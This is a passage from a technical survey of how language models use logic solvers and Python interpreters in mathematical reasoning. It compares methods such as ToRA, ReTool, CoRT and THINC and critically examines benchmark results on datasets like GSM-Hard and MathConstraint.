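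The paper concludes that models with 14 to 32 billion parameters can match GPT-5 when they use a solver, but its detailed results support this better for some models than for others. With a solver, Qwen3-32B scored between 95.0% and 97.6% on the three datasets. Gemma3-27B scored between 80.7% and 89.6%, and it did better with chain of thought on two of the datasets.

*Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, by Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025), found a similar change in errors. Their system identifies the type of reasoning a problem needs and picks one of four solvers, a choice that the Logic-LM team had made by hand. GPT-4o chose the expected solver 98.0% of the time and scored 92.1% on a mixture of five datasets, compared with 29.0% when solvers were assigned at random.

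Choosing a solver was much easier than translating problems for it. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 97.7% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o, but scored only 12.6% on the mixed problems because most of its translations were invalid. Training it on GPT-4o's translations raised its score to 50.1%. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose slightly better than GPT-4o but scored only 73.4%, again mainly because of invalid formulas. GPT-4o's errors were mostly semantic, although that category also included cases where it misread the solver's output.

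Even the best models make syntactic errors in less common languages. *DatalogBench* (2026) asked models to write Datalog programs. In one meant to list the adjacent pairs of words in a text, Claude Opus 5 used a relation called `Adjacent` without defining it, so the program didn't compile. In another case, the generated line closely follows the English phrase "the minimum weight of the edges out of node" but is wrong in Datalog. Improvements in first-order logic or Python evidently don't carry over completely to every formal language.

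### Soft logic and translating back

A more recent approach lets the solver work around bad formulas. In ordinary logic, one wrong formula can contradict the rest and make the whole problem unsolvable. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) allows the system to drop some formulas.

Their method first removes obviously malformed formulas. If more than one formula is malformed, or if the question itself is, it falls back on chain of thought. If the remaining formulas contradict one another, Z3 looks for the consistent set with the greatest total weight. Each formula's weight is *w* = exp(−*H*), where *H* is the model's average uncertainty per token when it wrote the formula, so formulas with lower uncertainty count for more. If several answers are still possible, the system looks for a single missing fact that would decide between them and asks the model whether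 the text or common sense supports it. This step could supply the missing statement that Harry is a person.

With GPT-5.4, the method scored 90.0% on LogicalDeduction and 98.6% on ProofWriter, compared with 76.6% and 87.1% for chain of thought. The baseline is suspiciously low, given that the older GPT-5 scored 100% on LogicalDeduction with chain of thought in tests by Wang, Seggoju and Paschke. Wang, Wei and colleagues limited outputs to 1,000 tokens, which may have cut some chains of thought short. A comparison with Logic-LM under the same limit is probably fairer, and the new method scored 0 to 3.6 points higher than Logic-LM on the four datasets.

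In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, giving every formula the same weight lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, while removing the filter for malformed formulas lowered it by 16.5 points on FOLIO. The model answered more than half of the FOLIO questions through the chain-of-thought fallback, so much of the method's robustness comes from detecting and discarding bad translations.

Soft logic can't correct a wrong formula that is consistent with all the others. In the golf puzzle, `Dan > Eve` contradicts nothing, so the system would keep it. It would then find several possible answers and look for a missing fact instead of the false one. A model that confidently misreads a sentence would also give the wrong formula a high weight.

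Translating the formulas back into English at least allows a comparison with the original text. Xu and colleagues describe ∀uto∃val, a 2024 method that translates in both directions to check whether a formula keeps its meaning. In the pool puzzle, the wrong formula would come back as "every member uses the pool", which clearly differs from "only members use the pool".

Translating a formal statement back into English to check it against the original works only if the second translation doesn't repeat the mistake made in the first. A model that wrongly treats a larger number as a higher place would translate "Dan finished above Eve" as `Dan > Eve`, then translate that back into the original sentence, so the check would miss the error. Using a different model for the return translation should help, unless both models make the same mistake.

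Checking one sentence at a time also misses errors in how the formulas fit together. `NaziGermanPolitician(HeinrichSchmidt)` translates back correctly into "Heinrich Schmidt was a Nazi German politician", but the prover can't derive from it that he was German.

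## Calling the solver repeatedly during reasoning

In the methods described above, the solver normally runs once, after the model has finished its translation. Logic-LM also returns error messages to the model so that it can correct the translation. Later systems let the model run code at any point in a solution, read the result and continue. The results become part of the model's input, so they can affect how it sets up the rest of the problem as well as how accurately it calculates.

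### How the loop works

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, brought this pattern to mathematics. A ToRA model writes some reasoning in English and then a program. An interpreter runs the program and appends the output to the text, and the model continues from there. In outline, the procedure is:

```
history = the problem
session = a new Python session
repeat up to the maximum number of rounds:
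    text = the model's continuation of history,
           up to a final answer or the end of a block of code
    history = history + text
    if text contains a final answer: return it
    output = the result, or error message, of running the code in session
    history = history + output
```

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the state of this loop as (*x*, *H*, *E*), where *x* is the problem, *H* the history and *E* the condition of the Python session. If the model writes code *a* and Python returns *o*, the next state is (*x*, *H* + *a* + *o*, *E*′). In this system, variables persist between runs. Some other systems start a new session each time, so the model has to repeat any definitions it needs.

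*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the loop corrects an error. The problem is to count the values of *N* from 1 to 1,000 for which a greedy method pays *N* cents with the fewest possible coins. The coins are worth 1, 10 and 25 cents, and the greedy method always takes the largest coin that fits.

| Round | What the model writes | What Python returns |
|---|---|---|
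| 1 | A test that calls a function named `greedy` but doesn't define it | An error: the name `greedy` is not defined |
| 2 | A remark that the functions belong in the same place, then the test again with the definition included | Two coin counts for each of five amounts, including (9, 6) for 42 cents |

The pair (9, 6) means the greedy method uses nine coins to make 42 cents (25, 10 and seven 1s), although six are enough (four 10s and two 1s). The model eventually gives the correct answer, 610.

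If the model had defined `greedy` but left out the 10-cent coin, Python would have reported no error, and the model would have had to detect the mistake from the numbers.

ToRA's trained models were allowed three runs per problem but averaged 1.02, so they hardly used the loop. Even so, on MATH, a set of competition problems, ToRA's format beat programs alone by 9.8 points with GPT-4 and by 6.7 points with Meta's LLaMA-2. Most of that gain presumably came from the English reasoning around the program. In a sample of 100 failures on MATH, Gou and colleagues attributed 38% to faulty reasoning and 18% to syntax or runtime errors that the model failed to fix after retrying.

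### Training with examples and rewards

Training usually begins with worked examples. Gou and colleagues had GPT-4 solve problems in the loop, kept about 16,000 solutions that reached the right answer, and trained smaller models to imitate them. In this kind of training, the loss measures how improbable the model finds the example text, and training reduces it. ToRA's loss covers only the text that a model is supposed to write:

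loss = −Σ log P(reasoning and code in round *i* | problem and everything before round *i*)

Python's outputs appear only after the conditioning bar, so the model reads them but is not trained to predict them. Including them in the loss would train the model to execute code itself, by predicting what Python will print.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem with a live interpreter. A rule compares its final answer with the known one, and training makes the more successful attempts more probable. In ReTool, a right answer receives a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. There is no reward for using the tool or for writing code that runs, so the model has to learn by trial and error when writing code helps.

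Feng and colleagues made their starting examples by replacing the hand calculations in existing English solutions with code and its output. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and tested it on AIME, a US competition with 30 problems a year for strong secondary-school students. Each score is an average over 32 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | – |
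| Examples with code only | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Examples and reinforcement learning, text only (over 1,000 steps) | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Examples and reinforcement learning, with Python (400 steps) | 67.0 | 49.3 |

During reinforcement learning with Python, the average solution shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, and the share of solutions containing code rose to nearly 98%. The model also learned to repair broken code, although its training examples were not designed to teach this.

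ReTool's 27-point lead over text-only training on AIME 2024 depends a good deal on the starting model. Feng and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen that had already learned long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and it scored 72.5% on AIME 2024 and 54.3% on AIME 2025. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same starting model at 72.9% and 59.0% without any tool. The test settings differed slightly, but ReTool's training doesn't seem to have made a model that could already reason well in writing any more accurate.

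### Models that already reason at length

Li and colleagues designed their method, CoRT, for such models. They found that the models wastefully worked through long calculations in English before turning to Python, and often rechecked Python's arithmetic without code. Adding a sentence about using Python to the start of the reasoning raised the share of solutions with code from 50% to 90%, but both habits remained.

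The team therefore edited solutions to 30 AIME problems by hand. They inserted a suggestion to use Python where the model started a tedious calculation, and a reminder such as "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations" where it began to recheck a result. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on these 30 solutions, had it attempt 820 more problems, removed the solutions that were wrong or showed either habit, and trained on the rest.

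The resulting model averaged 81.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 77.5% for the original, and used about 30% fewer tokens on AIME. The careful editing mainly reduced token use. A model trained on 800 solutions made with only the opening hint scored slightly higher, at 81.8%, while training on the 30 edited solutions alone gave 77.8%, almost the same as the original.

Reinforcement learning was too expensive for the team at that size, so they tried it on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They excluded Python's output from the loss because including it made training more likely to collapse. They also subtracted 0.1 from the reward if every piece of code in a solution failed. This penalty raised AIME 2024 accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points, but a penalty of 0.5 made the models worse, perhaps by discouraging them from trying code. The two final models averaged 56.4% and 58.3%, up from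 48.1% before training. DeepScaleR, a model of the same size trained without tools, scored 56.3%.

Newer models can have the opposite problem of ignoring the interpreter. When Cheng, Zhang and colleagues offered Python to Qwen3-30B-Thinking on BeyondAIME, a harder set of competition problems, it made almost no calls in 400 attempts, but its accuracy still fell from 66.0% to 58.0%. The instructions about the tool alone apparently disrupted its reasoning.

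Their recipe covers every stage of training, and several of its findings are about what the model should imitate. They compared two teachers that were about equally accurate, one that made many short calls building on earlier results and one that wrote long, self-contained programs. Students of the first teacher made 29.3 calls per problem and wrote 37,200 tokens on average. Students of the second made 1.2 calls, wrote 68,300 tokens and were less accurate. Choosing problems on which the teacher did much better with Python than without it, instead of selecting them at random, also raised the student's score on HMMT, another competition, from 69.6% to 75.0%.

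After training only on solutions with code, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 34.1% on BeyondAIME without Python, down from 54.3%, and 44% of its solutions hit the length limit. It kept writing programs even though it couldn't run them, made up the outputs and reasoned from those. Adding solutions written entirely in English to the training data raised the score to 49.0%.

The length of supervised training also matters. The team started reinforcement learning from versions of the 30-billion-parameter model that had been through the examples 1, 8 and 16 times, and only the eight-pass version trained stably. After one pass, the model called Python often but not usefully. After 16 passes, it was more accurate than after eight, but it had started to copy incidental features of the teacher's solutions and sometimes produced very improbable tokens. Training also collapsed when the team updated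 the model four times on each batch of solutions, because by the later updates the solutions came from an outdated version of the model.

The finished model, TRICE-30B, can work with or without Python, which makes it a modern counterpart to the no-solver ablation. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Original model, no tool | TRICE-30B, no tool | TRICE-30B, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
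| HMMT 2025 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.3 |

Without Python, TRICE-30B scores between 8.0 and 11.5 points lower, on problems far harder than those in GSM8K. Codex lost 50.8 points because it had to answer immediately after writing its program. TRICE-30B can write up to 80,000 tokens, and its mixed training taught it to work without the tool. The loss can be much larger when a model has not kept that ability, as happened with the student trained only on solutions with code.

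### Why tools might extend what a model can do

Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that an interpreter makes new kinds of solution possible, as well as making existing ones more reliable. A model's *support* is the set of solutions it can produce with a probability above zero. Their argument starts from an earlier theorem that text-only reinforcement learning can change the probabilities of solutions in the support but cannot add new ones.

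Taken literally, this is a weak restriction, because a language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability. Lin and Xu therefore use *empirical support*, which contains only solutions whose probability is at least some threshold ε. They prove that for some problems, a model has a strictly larger empirical support with a tool than without one.

The proof imagines a tool that works as a *random oracle*. For each new input, the oracle returns a string of *m* random bits, and it always returns the same string for the same input. A model with access can look up the string. A model without access can only guess, with a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of being right, so for a solution *y* that needs the string:

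P(*y* without the tool) = P(*y* with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

Suppose a model with the tool produces the solution 20% of the time and the string has 40 bits. Without the tool, the probability is about 2 in 10 trillion, so any sensible threshold lies between these two probabilities.

The proof assumes that the model cannot work out the oracle's answer. But a model could in principle carry out any Python calculation in writing, so the proof applies most directly to tools that supply information the model lacks. It also shows less than the theorem states about the solutions a text-only model already has. A model with a tool could ignore it and reproduce all of those solutions, but a real model that assigns some probability to tool calls may push some of them below the threshold. A model may also use a tool badly, as Qwen3's lower score when offered Python suggests.

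Their other argument fits Python better. It concerns *feasible support*, the set of strategies that a model can carry out within a budget of *B* tokens. Solutions that use the same algorithm count as the same strategy, and a strategy is feasible if at least one version of it has a probability above zero and fits the budget. Consider a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to *N*:

```python
total = 0
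for n in range(1, N + 1):
    total += n
print(total)
```

The program is the same length whether *N* is 10 or 10 million, apart from a few more digits in *N* itself. A written trace has to record each new total, so at ten tokens per step it would take 10,000 tokens for *N* = 1,000 and 100 million for *N* = 10 million. With the 16,384-token limit in Lin and Xu's experiments, the trace would run out of space after about 1,600 steps. For any fixed budget, a large enough *N* makes the trace too long while the program still fits. The budget includes the tool's output, so the program must print only the total.

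Lin and Xu's theorem applies to particular strategies. It rules out adding the numbers up to 10 million by following the long loop in writing, but a model that knows the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2 can get the answer, 50,000,005,000,000, in one line. Lin and Xu would count the formula as a different strategy. A problem becomes unsolvable without the tool only if the model has no shorter method. The theorem also counts tokens and not running time, so a program that would take a century to finish still counts as feasible.

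One test of the theory compared a version of Qwen3-8B trained to use Python with the original model working in text. The two were tested on Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very hard competition problems, and scored by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled solutions is correct. A high *k* gives a rough idea of what a model can solve at all.

| Benchmark | pass@1, Python | pass@1, text | pass@256, Python | pass@256, text |
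|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3 | 35.9 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

The model with Python stayed ahead at every number of samples *k* from 1 to 256. At 256 samples, the AIME differences are only two and three problems, so most of the evidence comes from Omni-MATH-512. There, 15.4% of the problems were solvable only with Python and 1.8% only without it. The 1.8% is consistent with the doubt about the proof, since the model with Python failed to solve a few problems that it could solve without it.

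The two models in the comparison differ in both Python access and training, since only the Python model had reinforcement learning. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model, but their pass@k comparison uses the untrained one. They cite earlier findings that text-only reinforcement learning tends to improve pass@1 without improving pass@k at high *k*. If that holds here, Python accounts for most of the difference, but a trained text model would have made the comparison fairer.

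### Rewarding earlier tool use

Lin and Xu noticed that their model usually did most of its reasoning in English and called Python late. They wanted to encourage earlier calls, but adding a small reward bonus for them made training collapse because of how the training algorithm calculates its signal.

The algorithm is a form of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several solutions to the same problem and gives each one an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose four solutions are all correct, and their bonuses for using code early are 0.10, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.10. Subtracting the average removes the correctness reward, since all four received the same one. Dividing by the standard deviation,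 about 0.08, turns the bonuses into advantages of roughly 1.3, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. Training therefore strongly discourages two correct solutions only because they used Python later.

Their alternative, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), calculates the advantage from correctness alone and adjusts it afterwards:

*A* = *A*₀ + clip(δ × (*p* − average *p*) / average length, −*kA*₀, *kA*₀)

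Here *A*₀ is the advantage for correctness, *p* is the position of the first code call, and δ is negative, so earlier calls get a higher value. The clip function keeps the adjustment within a fraction *k* of *A*₀ (0.7 or 0.9 in the experiments, and unrelated to the *k* in pass@k). If a correct solution has a positive advantage, its advantage therefore stays positive however late it calls Python. If every solution in the group is correct, *A*₀ and the adjustment are both zero.

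ASPO made the model call Python earlier and more often. On AIME 2025, the first call moved from around token 4,000 to around token 1,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed the same. Lin and Xu fairly present the unchanged accuracy as proof that the method is safe, but it also suggests that calling Python earlier and more often does not in itself improve accuracy.

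### Reasoning almost entirely in code

In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) present THINC, a method in which the model plans once in English and then writes only code until it gives the answer. Each block of code can build on earlier outputs. They trained models on 12,200 examples of this format and then used reinforcement learning. Unlike the teams behind ToRA and CoRT, they left Python's output in the loss during supervised training, having found that excluding it made no significant difference.

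In one example, the problem is to count the whole numbers up to 100 that equal *a* + *b* + *ab* for two different positive whole numbers *a* and *b*. In its plan, the model rewrites the expression as (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) − 1 and proposes trying all the pairs. The first program does so and prints 70, the correct answer. Four more programs check the count, for instance by redoing it from the rewritten expression. Some of the reasoning is still in English, but it has moved into the code comments.

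THINC-4B averaged 78.1% on five competition benchmarks. ASTER-4B, which starts from the same model but alternates English and code, averaged 73.8% and made nearly twice as many calls (11.1 per problem, compared with 6.1). The confidence intervals of the two averages overlap, so THINC-4B's reduction in calls is clearer than its gain in accuracy.

Hwang and colleagues report that 99.2% of THINC-4B's final answers were "grounded" in interpreter output, compared with 88.4% for ReTool. They counted an answer as grounded if it appeared in the output of at least one code block, so an answer could count even if the code didn't compute it. The model could work out the answer in its plan and have Python print it, or the number could appear by chance. One of the programs in the example prints 70 different numbers below 100, which would match most small answers. The 99.2% figure is still believable,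 because the THINC format leaves little room for calculation outside the code.

They also measured Recovery@k, the share of solutions that still reach the right answer among those whose first *k* blocks of code all fail with an error.

| System | After 1 failure | After 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| THINC-4B | 64–69% | 33.3% |
| THINC-4B before reinforcement learning | 42.9% | 19.1% |
| ASTER-4B | 52.1% | 18.5% |
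| rStar2-Agent-14B | 39.1% | 0% |

THINC-4B stayed between 64% and 69% after one, two or three failures and dropped to 54.5% after four. Its training examples contained no failed code, so it learned much of its ability to recover during reinforcement learning, as ReTool did. The figures for five failures probably rest on few solutions, because a competent model rarely makes five errors in a row. Each system is also scored only on problems where its own code failed, so the set of problems differs between systems. Recovery@k does not cover programs that run but return a wrong number.

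### Which habits go with success

Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, looked for habits that distinguish strong solutions. They gave three models the same set of symbolic puzzles and had a fourth model label the responses. The strongest model, Qwen3-8B, solved 66.5% of the puzzles, compared with 36.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also checked its intermediate results and worked backwards from the goal more often than the others. One of the clearest differences was in abandoning a failed approach, which Qwen3 did in 44% of its responses and the other two did in only 9% and 7%. All three models commonly broke the problem into smaller goals.

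The three models in this comparison differ in many other ways, so it does not establish that a given model's solutions are more likely to be right when they include more checking. In a better test, Payoungkhamdee and colleagues rewrote ReTool's training examples to include more of these habits, then repeated the whole training. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 49.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.6% to 52.8% for its coding version, but fell from 74.0% to 65.6% for Qwen3-8B. The habits seem to help models that lack them. Qwen3 already had them, and the new examples may have replaced its own, better way of reasoning with a shorter one.

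Feng and colleagues found that the last piece of code ran without errors in nearly all of ReTool's correct solutions, but in fewer and fewer of its incorrect ones as training went on. An error in the last piece of code is therefore a sign that the answer may be wrong, though hard problems may cause both the error and the wrong answer.

### Computing, searching and checking

How much a model would lose without the interpreter depends on how it uses it. If it only needs the interpreter for calculations, such as finding coordinates and lengths in a geometry problem, it already has a method and can write out the steps in text instead. This takes more tokens and again risks compounding errors, so the loss should be small for a few easy steps and grow with the number and size of the calculations.

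Searches are harder to replace. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, a polygon inside a circle has *m* sides of one length and *n* of another, and the question is how many pairs (*m*, *n*) up to 100 are possible. The model reasons its way to an equation:

*m* arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π

A program then tests all 10,000 pairs for a solution and prints 940. No model could write out that search in a reasonable space, but it could still look for a shortcut. At *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, the ends of the range, the left side equals *n*π/6 and *m*π/6. If one of *n* and *m* is below 6 and the other is above 6, the left side is below π at one end and above it at the other, so it must equal π somewhere in between. That gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs, and no other pair has a solution. Without the interpreter, the model has to find such an argument, which takes more mathematical insight than writing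 the loop. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues found that TRICE-30B used code more often for exploring and searching than for plain arithmetic, according to labels from another language model.

If the model uses Python to check an answer it has already worked out, removing Python hurts accuracy only when the check would have caught a mistake. Much tool use is for checking. In the version of CoRT trained with just the opening hint, 68.2% of the code was for verification (another passage in the paper gives 82.4%), compared with 48.9% in the version trained from the edited solutions.

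A check can also fail even when the tool works correctly. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues describe a counting problem in which Qwen3-30B-Thinking reasoned in English until it reached 2420/32, or 75.625. A count must be a whole number, so the model had made a mistake. It then wrote one program to check its work, but copied its faulty assumptions into the code and used a division that drops the remainder. Python returned 75, and the model gave that as its answer. TRICE-30B used the same formula but ran the intermediate steps in Python as it went, and got the correct answer, 88.

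## How the gain varies with the numbers, the problem and the model

A Python interpreter added 9 points to Codex's score on GSM8K, and between 8 and 11.5 points to TRICE-30B's scores on competition mathematics. In other tests, the change ranges from a small loss to a gain of 52 points. Most of this variation comes from how much exact computation a problem requires and how much of it the model can do by writing out the steps.

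### Larger numbers

GSM8K understates how much Python can improve accuracy, because most of its numbers are small enough for a language model to handle. Gao and colleagues therefore made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. In the bakery problem, for example, 200 loaves might become 4,816,372. Only the first line of the program would change, but a model using chain of thought would have to subtract 132 from 4,816,372 and then add 6 to 4,816,240. The table shows Codex's scores in percent.

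| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 19.7 | 5.0 | −14.7 |
| Chain of thought | 65.6 | 23.1 | −42.5 |
| PAL | 72.0 | 61.2 | −10.8 |

PAL's lead over chain of thought grew from 6.4 points to 38.1 on GSM-Hard. The scores in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table. They are 20.1% for chain of thought and 61.5% for PAL, which would make the lead 41.4 points. Using large numbers in the chain-of-thought examples did not help.

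Large numbers could cause arithmetic mistakes or confuse the reasoning. To find out which, the team compared Codex's chains of thought for the original and altered versions of 25 questions. In 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical, so arithmetic seems to be the main problem.

PAL's scores support this. Python handles seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones, so PAL's loss of 10.8 points must come from worse programs or from faults in the altered questions. Chain of thought lost 42.5 points. If 10.8 of those were lost for the same reasons, arithmetic would account for the other 31.7, or about three quarters of the loss.

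Some of the altered questions are probably faulty. For example, if a bakery with 200 loaves sells 4,816,372, the correct program returns a negative number of loaves. With Python, the four later models that Sprague and colleagues tested averaged well above Codex on GSM8K but about the same on GSM-Hard. They did better than Codex with chain of thought, so Python's lead over chain of thought on GSM-Hard was smaller, at 22 points.

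### Repeated sampling and stronger models

Python's lead on GSM8K also shrinks when the answer comes from a vote over many solutions, or when the model is better. The table shows results from Lyu and colleagues. The last column gives Faithful CoT's lead as a share of the baseline's errors.

| Setting | Faithful CoT | Baseline | Lead | Share of errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, one solution | 72.3 | 63.3 (chain of thought) | 9.0 | 25% |
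| Codex, vote over 40 solutions | 80.0 | 78.0 (chain of thought) | 2.0 | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 95.0 | 91.8 (best baseline) | 3.2 | 39% |

Voting raised the accuracy of chain of thought by 14.7 points but that of Faithful CoT by only 7.7, because Python had already prevented many of the mistakes that voting removes. Neither voting nor Python corrects a consistent misreading of the question, which may be why both methods reach close to 80% with voting.

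Voting has also become less important as models have improved. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) compares systems from three years of the AIMO contests, which set 50 mathematics problems. The 2024 winner solved 29 problems with 48 votes per problem, and the 2025 winner solved 34 with 64. The system the paper describes solved 42 with only eight votes and no further training of the model. The problems change each year, so the scores are not directly comparable.

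GPT-4's lead is small for a different reason, a ceiling effect. Its baseline was already 91.8%, so a solver could have added at most 8.2 points. The solver added 3.2 points, fewer than with Codex, but this avoided 39% of GPT-4's errors, a larger share than with Codex.

The leading models now score above 95% on GSM8K, which leaves almost no room for improvement. *Achieving >97% on GSM8K* (2024) reported a score above 97% in April 2024. Given Cobbe and colleagues' estimate of how many questions are broken or ambiguous, a model at 97% can gain only about 1.3 points from any tool. Memorized answers don't seem to explain such scores, at least for GPT-5.4, which scored 96.8% in Ni's tests on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with different numbers.

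### Problems that require a search

Python still makes a large difference to current models when a problem requires a search through many possibilities. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 329 such problems of 39 types in *MathConstraint*. One type involves colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, and another involves scheduling golfers so that no two play together more than once. The model must either give an arrangement that meets every condition or state that none exists, and a solver checks the answer.

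The team tested twelve models available in April 2026. Each model answered once without tools and once with the option of running Python up to eight times. The Python environment included general-purpose constraint solvers. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Without tools | With Python | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 | +34.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 | +21.2 |
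| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 | +52.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 66.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4 | 66.3 | +18.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9 | 62.3 | +37.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9 | 59.9 | +24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.0 | 36.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5 | 31.9 | +23.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 28 points is the average for six leading models. Over all twelve, the average is just under 20.

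Without tools or extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below the 30.7% that a program would have got by always answering "no solution". It nearly always answered that a solution existed, but it gave a valid arrangement for only about 19% of the 228 problems that had one. Finding a valid arrangement may mean trying and rejecting thousands of partial ones.

The models searched in different ways. Grok 4.20 used Z3 in 44% of its Python calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro split most of its calls between Z3 (26%) and PySAT (32%), a library of solvers for true-or-false conditions. The two Claude models mostly wrote brute-force loops that tried one possibility after another (60% of calls for Sonnet and 54% for Opus), with PySAT as their second choice. Sonnet made the largest gain of any model while relying mainly on brute force. Half of Llama's calls used NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The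 team does not list NetworkX among the packages in its Python environment, so some of those calls may have failed.

The weak results for the DeepSeek models are partly due to the limit of eight runs, which the team did not mention to the models. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the limit without submitting an answer on 180 of the 329 problems. The team then checked the last text the model had written for each of these problems and found a correct answer in only 19 cases. GPT-5.5 reached the limit on 88 problems, but its last text contained a correct answer for 67 of them.

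Pati and colleagues also measured accuracy with the recorded solutions cut off after four runs, and some models lost up to 37 points. This probably overstates the effect of a shorter limit, because a model that had known about the limit might have planned its calls better. But it shows that successful solutions often took several rounds of writing and correcting code.

The benchmark may also overstate the typical benefit of Python, because the team kept only problems that at least one leading model had failed. On an easier set of 266 problems, Sonnet gained 14.6 points with Python and GPT-5.5 gained 4.1, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 82.7% to 71.8%.

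### Engineering formulas and generated puzzles

Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *ENGTRACE*, found much smaller effects on engineering problems, such as calculating the volume of a chemical reactor. Their benchmark generates exam-style questions from 150 templates in five branches of engineering. On a subset of 450 questions, they offered a Python interpreter to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Sonnet used it on two thirds of the questions, and GPT-5.4 mini made fewer arithmetic errors in the steps leading to its correct answers. Neither model's accuracy changed by more than 5 points.

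Claude Sonnet 5 had little room to improve because it scored 98.7% on the full benchmark without tools. GPT-5.4 mini had more room, scoring about 85% on the same benchmark at its default settings, which the interpreter test used. Human experts attributed most of the wrong answers they read to calculation slips, which an interpreter should prevent, but only if the model uses it for the right calculation. Medium-effort reasoning without an interpreter raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 11.8 points.

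*BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of problems, with 44 tasks that run from sums and averages to Sudoku and other puzzles that require search. A program generates new problems for each test. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over the easy, medium and hard tasks.

| Model | No tools | Code | Code, calculator and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 79.8 | 83.6 |
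| GPT-5 mini | 65.8 | 77.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 38.1 | 57.7 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1 | 71.1 | 74.3 |

Running code added 14.3 to 26.4 points on the hard tasks but only 3.1 to 13.5 on the easy ones. Of the three tools compared, code execution brought the largest improvements, and web search added only 0.3%. The small gain from web search makes sense, because each problem contains all the information needed to solve it and nobody has published its answer.

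GPT-5 nano gained another 24.3 points when it had a calculator and web search as well as code, which is strange because Python can do anything a calculator can and web search hardly helped. Its score with all three tools matches the one in the benchmark's main results, for which the GPT-5 models used maximum reasoning effort. If the code-only test used less, part of the 24.3 points comes from longer reasoning. The other GPT-5 scores may have the same problem, so the table is better evidence that code helps on hard tasks than of exactly how much it helps.

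A model that can't use a tool well also gains less from it. Srivastava and colleagues report tool-use success rates of 94.2% for GPT-5 and 41.2% for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model.

### Offering a tool and requiring it

In PAL and Faithful CoT, every answer comes from the solver, so the score measures how often the model writes a correct program. In *MathConstraint*, where the prompt tells the model it "may optionally call tools", and in *ENGTRACE*, the models chose when to call a tool, so their scores depend on those choices as well as on how well they used it.

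If a model calls the tool on a share *c* of questions, and calling it raises the chance of a correct answer on those questions by *d* on average, then:

overall gain = *c* × *d*

The gain is zero if the model never calls the tool, and close to zero if it calls the tool only on questions it would have answered correctly anyway. A small gain from an optional tool is therefore weak evidence about how much the tool could help. Gull and colleagues point out that their result limits the gain from offering an interpreter but leaves open the gain from requiring the model to use it.

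Requiring a model to use a tool can also make the tool look worse than it is, because the model has to write a program even for questions that are poorly suited to one. This happened with Faithful CoT on StrategyQA. A model that can choose whether to use the tool can answer such questions in English.

Models often choose badly when deciding whether to use a tool. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt every GSM8K question eight times without a tool. They classed a question as simple for a model if the model answered it correctly in at least half of the attempts, and as complex otherwise. Each model then tried the questions again with an optional tool. The table shows accuracy in percent and the average number of tool calls per question for four of the models.

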